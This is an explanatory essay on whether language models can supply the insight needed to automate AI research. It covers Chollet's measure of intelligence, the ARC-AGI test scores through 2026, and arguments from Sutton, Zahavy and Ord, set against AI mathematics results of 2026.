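# Does AI lack the new ideas needed to automate AI research?

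## The argument, and the question about missing discoveries

Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop better ones, which includes choosing what to study, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. Companies that build large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, already use the models for parts of this work. If the models could do all of it, each generation would help build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress could become very fast. Some critics think this cannot happen. They argue that research advances through insight, meaning an idea that changes which problem researchers tackle or how they tackle it, and that language models have no such ideas to offer because they only rearrange what people already know.

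The best-known version of this doubt began as an interview question from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he asked Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, what he made of the fact that the models had memorised nearly all of human knowledge but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and infer a cure.

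The Dwarkesh Podcast (2023) released that interview on 8 August 2023. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he asked the question "only two years ago", but he links to the 2023 recording, and when he spoke with Amodei again in 2026 he began with "We talked three years ago." The extra year matters a little because the models of mid-2023 were weak. Amodei said in the 2023 interview that they made "really dumb mistakes" when proving fairly simple theorems.

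Amodei conceded most of the point. The models showed what he called ordinary creativity, such as writing a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, and they drew the connections an ordinary person would draw, but he agreed that they had made no big discovery. He thought they had the knowledge a discovery requires but not yet the skill, which they would gain as companies trained larger models. He was thinking particularly of biology, where a researcher needs to know many things, whereas a physicist has to think up a formula. But this didn't quite address Patel's question of why such a huge advantage in memory had not already made up for mediocre skill somewhere, and Amodei said he didn't really have an answer to that.

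### Replies up to 2025

The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in 2023 with a joke that the models had made the connections and "we just haven't asked them". He was less sure of this by February 2025, when he reprinted the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* and passed on Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer. Patel kept asking, and his April 2025 interview with the forecasters Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI 2027*, has a chapter called "Why LLMs aren't making discoveries".

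If Tabarrok was right the first time, prompting the models in the right way should produce discoveries, but it is hard to know what to ask. In 2025 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed a way around this problem in *LLM Daydreaming*, a direct reply to Patel. Gwern identified two differences between people and language models. Models stop learning after training, and Gwern knew of no one in history with amnesia for new events who had produced a major novelty. Models also run only when prompted, while people keep thinking when they have no task and have ideas in the middle of doing something else.

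Gwern's remedy was a loop that runs in the background:

1. A program draws two concepts at random from a store of facts.
2. One model looks for a connection between them that is not obvious.
3. Another model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Whatever passes goes back into the store, where it can combine with everything else.

The loop can work only if judging an idea is easier than having one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. The search would also be large. A store of n facts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million facts give about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them worthless. Gwern saw no easy way to shorten the list, since the most far-fetched pairs may be the valuable ones. He guessed, by analogy with humans, that the search could make a model up to twenty times as expensive to run. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight,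 which would partly explain why no company had built one.

In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes trying to build a system that generates new ideas by connecting existing ones. At first, he gave 2025 models two random ideas and got vague connections, such as touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium", with no explanation of what that would look like. The models also kept returning the same few facts when asked for any concrete fact, so he collected facts by hand, twenty at a time, one discipline after another. The output improved once he restricted the ideas to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem in a subject he knew well. He then got a few ideas that were new to him and looked promising, and concluded that the method "kind of works".

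This is weak evidence because it is one programmer's opinion of his own prototype, and an idea that was new to Goedecke may not have been new to specialists. The changes he had to make are more informative, because the loop became useful when people supplied the question and judged the answers, the parts of research that critics say the models cannot do.

Another possible reply is that models have already made discoveries and nobody has been counting them. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, Goedecke said he saw new ideas daily in a trivial sense, since a model that fixes a bug in unpublished code produces something nobody has written before. He was unimpressed by two other examples, a 2023 system that found new results in combinatorics and a study in which LLM-generated ideas came out as more novel than human ones. He thought the study's "novel" ideas were mostly just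 more random, and he compared a model that relies on an automatic checker to a random number generator attached to a test for primes, which finds primes without any understanding of them. That comparison seems too harsh to the combinatorics result. If a model's guesses pass the checker far more often than random guesses would, the model is contributing something, and the pass rate would show how much.

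Goedecke rejected outright the claim that language models cannot innovate in principle because they predict likely text. He argued that people also form ideas by recombining what they have read and experienced, so anyone who counts this against the models must explain human inspiration without making it supernatural. He guessed that nobody had yet built the right harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act. Many people had built harnesses for writing code, but almost nobody had built one for having ideas. He admitted that mathematics was awkward for this view, because models need no laboratory to do mathematics, yet at that time they had produced little of interest there.

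### Wolf's charge, and what counts as new

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thought better software would not be enough. He wrote in *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025 that the models were doing "manifold filling", or filling in the gaps between things people already know. He argued partly from his own experience. He had been a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, but when he started a PhD he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who couldn't invent anything that was not already in a book. Wolf thought AI companies were producing the same kind of student, and on current trends he expected "a country of yes-men on servers". The companies measured progress with very hard exams whose answers somebody already knew, while the breakthroughs he cared about came from people who doubted the textbook, such as Copernicus, who proposed that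 the Earth moves around the Sun.

Some of Wolf's readers brought up move 37, a startling move that the program AlphaGo made in 2016 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Wolf compared it to a straight-A student's answer, because the rules of Go had already defined the problem. He said an Einstein-level feat would be to invent Go, and Fortune (2025) reported that he was still making this comparison in June 2025.

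Wolf and Patel were asking for different things. Patel's imagined cure is a case of recombination, which joins known ideas, often from distant fields, into a result nobody had stated. Move 37 answers a posed problem, meaning one already stated precisely enough for others to recognise a correct answer. Inventing Go would mean producing a new concept, meaning a definition, question or framework that did not exist before and that opens up further work. Wolf complains that the models have not connected previously unrelated facts, which is a complaint about recombination, but his standard for success is usually a new concept. One of his examples of a paradigm shift, the proposal to use the bacterial immune system CRISPR for editing genes, looks a good deal like recombination as he tells it, since it puts a known mechanism to a new use.

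The boundaries are blurry in practice, because a mathematician may have to invent a concept to solve a posed problem, but they still matter for interpreting the evidence. In 2025 Wolf was "quite convinced" that AI would soon find at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' own, and he said at the time that this would not meet his standard. So the famous open problems that AI systems have since solved do not by themselves refute him, though they are strong evidence against the broader view that the models could produce nothing new.

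### Two premises

Put as plainly as possible, the sceptical argument runs:

1. AI systems cannot supply insight.
2. AI research needs insight.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot automate AI research.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Amodei, Gwern and Goedecke all disputed the premise that AI cannot supply insight. They granted that the models had not made big discoveries but blamed a fixable problem, whether lack of skill, frozen memory or missing software. Patel's question bears only on the premise about insight. The lack of discoveries by 2023, or by 2025, was a reason to suspect that AI could not make any, but that suspicion would weaken if discoveries began to arrive.

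Someone could also agree with all of Wolf's essay and still expect AI to automate AI research, if they think the research doesn't need much insight. Patel, who has since changed his mind, now takes roughly this view. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI research is full of verifiable proxies for progress, which are scores a machine can check, such as prediction error on unseen text.

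Others still find something like both premises persuasive. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering that large clusters of chips require. He writes that this will make experiments far easier to run but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature". As ideas become easier to test, the shortage of good ones limits research more.

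### Where insight enters a project, and what it costs

A machine-learning project has roughly five steps: choosing a question, forming an idea about it, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Writing code and running experiments carry out the idea, and any insight the project needs comes in the other three steps. Research taste is the related skill of choosing which experiments to run and deciding what to conclude from them.

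Amodei's account of his start in the field, in the 2023 interview with Patel, shows how hard it can be to say where the insight was. He joined a group at the Chinese company Baidu, which gave him the problem of building the best speech recognition system he could. The changes he tried hardly counted as ideas. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, which he described as "fiddling with some dials". The results improved in a very regular way. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in other areas, including a video game and robotics, and came to believe that making models bigger would work almost everywhere. That belief went on to shape the whole industry.

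A sceptic can say that the insight lay in the interpretation, since many people had similar results and did not draw the conclusion. One could argue instead that the conclusion came from cheap, unimaginative experiments, and that the pattern would have been obvious to a system able to run thousands of them. Amodei himself credited beginner's luck and said his obsession with the idea may have been random.

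A simple calculation shows how much is at stake if insight does stay with people. The figures are an illustration and measure nothing. Suppose insight takes a share s of the time in a research project and stays at human speed, while AI makes everything else k times faster. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes s + (1 − s)/k, so

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If a 100-day project includes 20 days spent on insight, and the other 80 days shrink tenfold to 8, the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. The speed-up cannot exceed 5, however fast the rest becomes, because the 20 days of insight remain.

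| Share of time on insight | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

So even if the sceptical argument is entirely sound, AI research could still go several times faster than it does now. The limit of 5 also assumes that AI doesn't speed up the thinking. If AI helped people do the thinking twice as fast, the 100-day project would take 18 days, with 10 for the thinking and 8 for the rest. That is a speed-up of about 5.6, which is past the limit.

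The formula rests on assumptions that may well be false. It assumes that the steps happen one after another, although a researcher can think about the next project while machines run the current one. It applies the same k to everything except insight, although AI can speed up coding much more easily than a training run that has to wait for chips. It also assumes that the shares stay fixed and that more experiments can't replace insight. These last two assumptions are probably the most doubtful. A laboratory that can run a thousand quick trials, where its researchers once thought hard and ran ten, may need less insight for each advance, which would lower s and raise the ceiling. But if the easy ideas run out and each advance takes more thought than the last, s rises and the ceiling falls.

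## François Chollet on skill, intelligence and the ARC tests

The calculation above assumes that insight stays with people. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made the most precise argument that it might. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he wrote that his field kept measuring the wrong thing. It measured skill, meaning how well a system performs a task, but he thought intelligence was the ability to acquire new skills.

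People easily confuse skill with intelligence because the two go together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it and could presumably have learned many other things. But a developer can give a machine a skill without giving it the ability to learn others, which Chollet called "buying" skill. One way is to write the knowledge in by hand, as IBM's engineers largely did for Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Another is to supply so much training data that nearly every situation the system encounters resembles one it has seen. Chollet's extreme case was a lookup table that stores situations with a good action for each and, in a new situation, copies the action from the nearest match. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game.

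His real-world example was OpenAI Five, a program that OpenAI trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions needed only days to find reliable ways to win.

### The definition

Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. In simplified form, his formula is

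I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T × GD_T / (P_T + E_T) ]

- I is the system's intelligence.
- T is one of the tasks that the system can learn to do well enough.
- ω_T is the value people place on doing that task well enough.
- GD_T is generalisation difficulty, or how far a good solution has to go beyond what would have been enough for the training examples.
- P_T is prior knowledge, or how much of the solution the system contains before it starts.
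- E_T is experience, or how much relevant new information the system receives while learning.

Chollet measured the last three by the length of computer programs. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, but only 700 bits are needed in addition to what can be copied from the system's starting state, then P_T is 0.3. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might go through.

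Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty (GD_T) of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. If the first needs 0.2 of experience, it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2, and if the second needs 0.5, it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The first therefore counts as twice as intelligent on this task. If the training examples already cover everything in the test, GD_T is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system performs.

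No general method exists for finding the shortest program that performs a given task, so nobody can calculate I for a real system. Chollet meant the formula as a guide to designing tests, and he didn't claim it was the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary in dialogue form, similarly says that efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence but may not be all there is to it.

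### What this implies for research

Nobody has a set of worked examples for an open research question. Chollet wanted tests to use tasks that were new to both the system and its developers, and research meets that requirement almost by definition. If a system's skill comes entirely from the training data and built-in knowledge its developers gave it, it should fail at research.

When Patel interviewed him in June 2024, Chollet accepted that companies could automate many jobs without general intelligence. If a job stays the same, a company can collect enough examples to cover it. Intelligence becomes necessary when the job changes or involves something that was not in the data.

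It is less clear how much of AI research is new in this sense. One training run looks much like the last, and a laboratory has records of thousands of them. Chollet wrote in 2019 that measuring skill is perfectly appropriate when the specified task is all anyone wants done. So his argument applies more strongly to choosing questions and interpreting surprising results than to writing code and running experiments.

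Chollet made a separate argument against runaway progress in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools. The resources going into science have grown exponentially, but he judged that progress had stayed roughly linear. He gave three reasons: the first people in a field make the easy discoveries, cooperation gets harder as a field grows, and newcomers have increasingly more to learn before they can contribute.

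The first reason applies to AI researchers as much as to human ones, but the last two seem weaker, since a company can copy a trained model along with everything it has learned. Steady progress can still be fast, though. Suppose, for illustration, that each advance takes twice as much work as the one before. If the amount of research doubles every 20 years, advances arrive about 20 years apart. If AI made research double every 2 years, they would arrive about 2 years apart, which is ten times faster but still steady. The essay therefore gives a reason to doubt an explosion, but not to doubt that AI can do research.

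### From grids to games

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which later became ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. A puzzle in this style might go as follows:

1. The first input has a blue shape of five squares on the left and a red shape of three on the right. The output has only the blue shape, moved down to the bottom edge. The rule might be to keep the blue shape, the left one or the larger one.
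2. The second input has a green shape of six squares on the left and a blue shape of four on the right. The output keeps the green shape, so the rule is not about blue.
3. In the third pair the larger shape is on the right, and it is the one that stays. So the rule is not about the left side either.
4. The test input has four shapes, in colours that none of the examples used. The solver has to draw the largest one at the bottom, with every square correct.

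The puzzle requires only a grasp of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Psychologists call this core knowledge, and people have it from birth or very early childhood. ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by Chollet, now runs the tests. Its *ARC-AGI Series* explains that if nobody needs specialised knowledge, a person and a machine start on a similar footing and the test can compare how well they learn.

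AI systems did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, did so well that the foundation wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. ARC Prize (2025) later described this as the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization", a large concession from the critics' side.

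The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the puzzles harder to solve by brute computing power, for example by combining several rules in one puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, the best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner a year later got 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

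ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but gets no instructions, rules or stated goal. The player has to work out by trial how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. In ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, the examples contain all the information needed to solve the puzzle.

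The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level, it compares the number of actions a system took with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time, then combines the results across levels and games. If the baseline for a level is 20 actions, a system that finishes in 20 gets full marks and one that takes 200 gets very few. A system that scores 1% may therefore have finished more than 1% of the levels, but slowly. The baseline is also demanding. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI also pointed out that nobody tells the models how the scoring works.

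Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses a separate, semi-private set for its official scores, and results from the two sets are not directly comparable.

### ARC-AGI-3 scores from March to December 2026

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best model at launch scored 0.51% on the semi-private games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, were still below 1% when the foundation studied 160 of their games. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

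OpenAI found this puzzling because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, so its staff examined how the model was playing. The problem was largely the foundation's harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

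Chollet accepted the point, telling The Decoder for its article *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that settings were fair if they were available to all users and not developed for the test. The headline comparison was less sound, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, while the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an official score.

In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the new model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. With a "provider adapter" that preserves its reasoning, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra also took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

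| Model | Games | Without retained reasoning | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | Not specified | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | Not specified | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from Faisal, who also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

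Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With retained reasoning, Astra scored 99.9%, and OpenAI's own estimate for Sol in *GPT-6 Astra* was about 30%. On either comparison, the model itself improved enormously in about two months.

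TNW also noted that in one run with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. This suggests that keeping track of a game mattered more than thinking at length about each move. Testing with the adapter also seems the fairer comparison with people, since the human testers could remember their earlier moves.

### Has a real gap closed?

Astra's result looks like a real advance by Chollet's standard. It took few actions, so it gained skill from little experience, on games whose contents the foundation had kept unpublished. Around the release of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when top models scored below 1%, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

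He had been more guarded that February, in a post that users quoted in intenex's discussion thread. He expected models to master the test in "about one year" and said that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted it. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because a rapid rise is weaker evidence of general ability if companies can raise scores by training for the test.

The formula divides by prior knowledge plus experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken during the game. A company could train a model on thousands of similar games beforehand, and the score would not reveal it. *ARC Prize 2025* raised a version of this worry about the earlier tests, concluding that AI reasoning was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". On this view, models reason well only where their training has given them plenty of relevant knowledge. The test can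 be compromised even if the private puzzles stay secret, because the models have become familiar with the kind of puzzle.

The results of narrow systems give this some support. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, got 13.33% on that test's public puzzles with a program that contains no neural network. Neither system could do much else, which fits the complaint in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. But neither came close to the top scores, and Astra is a general-purpose model that also writes software and analyses data. Familiarity probably explains part of Astra's rise to better than the median human on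 unpublished games, but it is less likely to explain nearly all of it.

Astra's way of playing is also relevant to Chollet's criticism of the focus on language models. In the 2024 interview he said that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly by drawing so much effort into language models. According to the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, had "plateaued on true generalization". He wanted systems that build a solution to each new problem much as a programmer does. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes the same position.

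ARC Prize found that Astra did something close to this. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. Zeng and colleagues had already built a harness that makes models write each game as a program, check the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. They reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8, using Claude Fable 5 to replay the games on which Opus did poorly, without changing either model. So Chollet seems to have been right about the method but too pessimistic about whether language models could use it.

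The tests also don't measure whether a system can work on a problem for months or years and carry what it learns into the next project, as research requires. Chollet's definition assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts afresh on every task, and Astra's adapter preserves reasoning only within a game. A model could therefore learn every game quickly and still be poor at such long-term work.

ARC Prize has never said that passing one of its tests would prove general intelligence. Its stated aim is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When models close one gap, the foundation looks for another. This is reasonable for test designers, but it means that no score on any one test could show that the gap has gone. How quickly models beat the tests is more informative. ARC-AGI-1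 took about five years to beat, ARC-AGI-2 less than two and ARC-AGI-3 about six months, though laboratories paid much more attention to the later ones.

The next gap on the list is invention. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not only applying known ones. Wolf similarly complains that AlphaGo played Go brilliantly but did not invent it. In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to discover the goal, but a designer has already chosen it and defined what counts as a win. A test of invention will be harder to build because its designers will have to score ideas they have not thought of.

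## Whether language models can invent: three arguments and the mathematics of 2026

There is no good test of invention yet, so the claim that language models cannot invent has to rest on arguments about how they work. In 2026 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that imitation alone cannot produce discoveries. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that models cannot make the kind of leap that led Einstein to general relativity, and the philosopher Toby Ord argued that proving theorems is only one part of mathematics. That year AI systems settled dozens of well-known open problems, so mathematics offers the most evidence for judging these arguments.

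### Sutton on imitation

Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward for what works. In a June 2026 talk, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he applied an old joke among researchers to generative AI: the work is novel and good, but the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He said that when a model's output is good, the quality usually comes from the examples it learned from, and that the model cannot evaluate whether anything it adds beyond those examples is worth keeping.

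Sutton describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention. A system produces different options, tests them and keeps what works. A model that only imitates produces options but doesn't test them or keep the best. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of its attempted proofs is correct. That proof would be hard to pick out from the 9,999 others that look much like it, but with a reliable check, anyone who can pay for 10,000 attempts can expect to find about one correct proof.

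Sutton exempts systems that evaluate their attempts from this argument, calling them "capable of true creativity and true discovery". His examples include AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, a language model that can run the code it writes and see whether it works. Companies now also train their leading models with reinforcement learning, so Sutton's argument does not apply to the agents that might automate research.

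The exemption is hard to reconcile with what Sutton told Patel in a September 2025 interview. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. Sutton disagreed. But Claude Code was developed in roughly this way, so if it can make discoveries, imitation was a good enough starting point.

The machine-learning researcher François Fleuret responds to even the narrow version by arguing that models learn the distribution of people who had new ideas. If so, a model that imitates those people well should sometimes have new ideas too. This answers Sutton's point about variation but not his point about evaluation. Published papers mostly record the ideas that survived, so a model could learn to write like an inventor without learning which inventions to abandon.

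### Zahavy on the leap to general relativity

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished:

- Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result. If rain wets the street and it is raining, the street is wet.
- Induction goes from many cases and results to a rule. After enough rainy days with wet streets, one infers that rain wets streets.
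- Abduction goes from a surprising result to an explanation. If the street is wet on a clear morning, it may have rained overnight, or a pipe may have burst.

The explanation can also be a rule that nobody has stated before, which is the kind Zahavy cares about. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of coming up with new premises.

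His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. A model learns by adjusting itself to reduce its prediction error, and before Einstein there was hardly any error to reduce. Newton's theory fitted nearly every observation. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its inertia, which is why heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that only minimised error might well have assumed the planet existed too, since that is far simpler than revising the theory of space and time.

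Einstein instead began in 1907 with the thought that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist released would seem to fall, all at the same rate, as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. He called this the equivalence principle, and it explained why weight and inertia match. He needed eight more years to turn the principle into equations. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered equations very close to the right ones, but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

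Zahavy concedes that an AI could do much of this. He thinks it could plausibly notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism contradicts Newton's absolute time, much as software flags a bug. Given Einstein's assumptions, it could plausibly derive his theory, and it might have caught his 1913 mistake.

These concessions weaken the argument from prediction error. A contradiction between two successful theories is also a reason to look for a new one, and by Zahavy's own account such a conceptual clash prompted Einstein's work. The remaining claim is that a model could not choose the new premises. But the match between weight and inertia was in print long before 1907, and the equivalence principle can be stated in ordinary words. A model could propose many candidate principles, work out what each implies and discard those that conflict with known facts. It is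 uncertain whether the model would find the right one in a reasonable time, and hindsight makes the search look easier than it was.

Zahavy argues that Einstein narrowed the search by imagining physical sensations, which a model trained on text has never had. He proposes giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act, for example by cutting the cable of a lift to see what happens. This may help, but he is generalising from one physicist. He also wrote that the ARC puzzles already test abductive reasoning, though without the physical simulation, and models have since mastered them. So even on his view, models can do some abduction and mainly lack physical intuition. He limits the proposal to the physical sciences and says that mathematics and computer science would need another kind of simulation.

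### Ord on questions and new fields

Ord's argument is about what mathematics involves, not how the models work. In an essay of 23 August 2026, *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he describes mathematics as a set of activities that machines have been taking over one at a time. Calculators and computers took over numerical calculation, software such as Mathematica took over much of the work of manipulating formulas, and AI is now taking over proof. He considers asking the right questions and opening new fields to be deeper activities than proof.

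Good questions are hard to find because there are so many bad ones. The number of possible statements that fit on a single line of a journal is greater than the number of particles in the observable universe. Ord points out that even a machine able to prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the unit distance problem by working through them all. (The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an AI had disproved the standard conjecture about it.) Mathematicians somehow find the important questions while generating only a tiny fraction of the others.

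He also tries to measure what a question contributes. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds one. This neatly shows that a question carries information, but it's a poor measure of work, because a proof that took three centuries to find also added one bit by this count.

Ord says there is very little evidence either way about whether AI systems have these abilities. He has doubts because nobody has a good benchmark for questions, so companies have no reliable reward for training the skill. Roberta Raileanu made a similar judgement about AI research in an ICML talk, *Superhuman Scientific Discovery*, saying that current systems are very good at varying and combining existing ideas but struggle to come up with their own research problems.

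Long proofs by language models are some indirect evidence against Ord's doubt. A long proof consists of smaller results, and whoever writes it has to think of them first. The number of possible smaller results explodes just as the number of possible questions does, so a model that produces a 200-page proof must be finding useful questions without trying them all. But a smaller result can be judged by whether it helps prove the theorem, and there is no standard as definite for a question chosen for its own sake.

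In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) suggests that choosing questions may not be a matter of ability at all. He wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to mathematics, because asking what will happen to it makes them spectators. If part of what makes a question important is that mathematicians care about it, a model cannot simply be better than they are at that part.

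Whether AI can found a new field is even harder to test. Ord's examples include probability theory, calculus and the geometry of curved spaces. Their importance became clear later, through the questions people used them to ask. An AI could have written down a concept like these this autumn without anyone yet recognizing its importance. The lack of an AI-founded field in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot found one.

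### Where the ideas in the proofs came from

Ord wrote before the largest results. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, along with a computer-checked version. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof within 88 hours.

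People may have supplied part of the idea behind the proof, though not the proof itself. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the problem for almost a year with the help of Claude and of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes both sides of the dispute that followed. OpenAI started its agents on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that carry $1 million each. Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on his Codex sessions, which contained all the drafts, and said he got no answer. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work, and that the two proofs differ significantly. But it could not rule out that anonymised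 data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If that is right, the August breakthrough did not reach the model through training, but earlier drafts might have, so the case is poor evidence that AI found the method unaided. It is better evidence that AI can evaluate its own attempts, an ability Sutton thinks pure generative models lack. The agents reached their solution before the computer check, which took another 17 hours, so they seem to have judged for themselves which of their many partial attempts to pursue.

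The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is a clearer case. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that involve three variables each. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, and the hypothesis said that the time any method needs must also grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation, which means that a method exists whose exponent grows more slowly than n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

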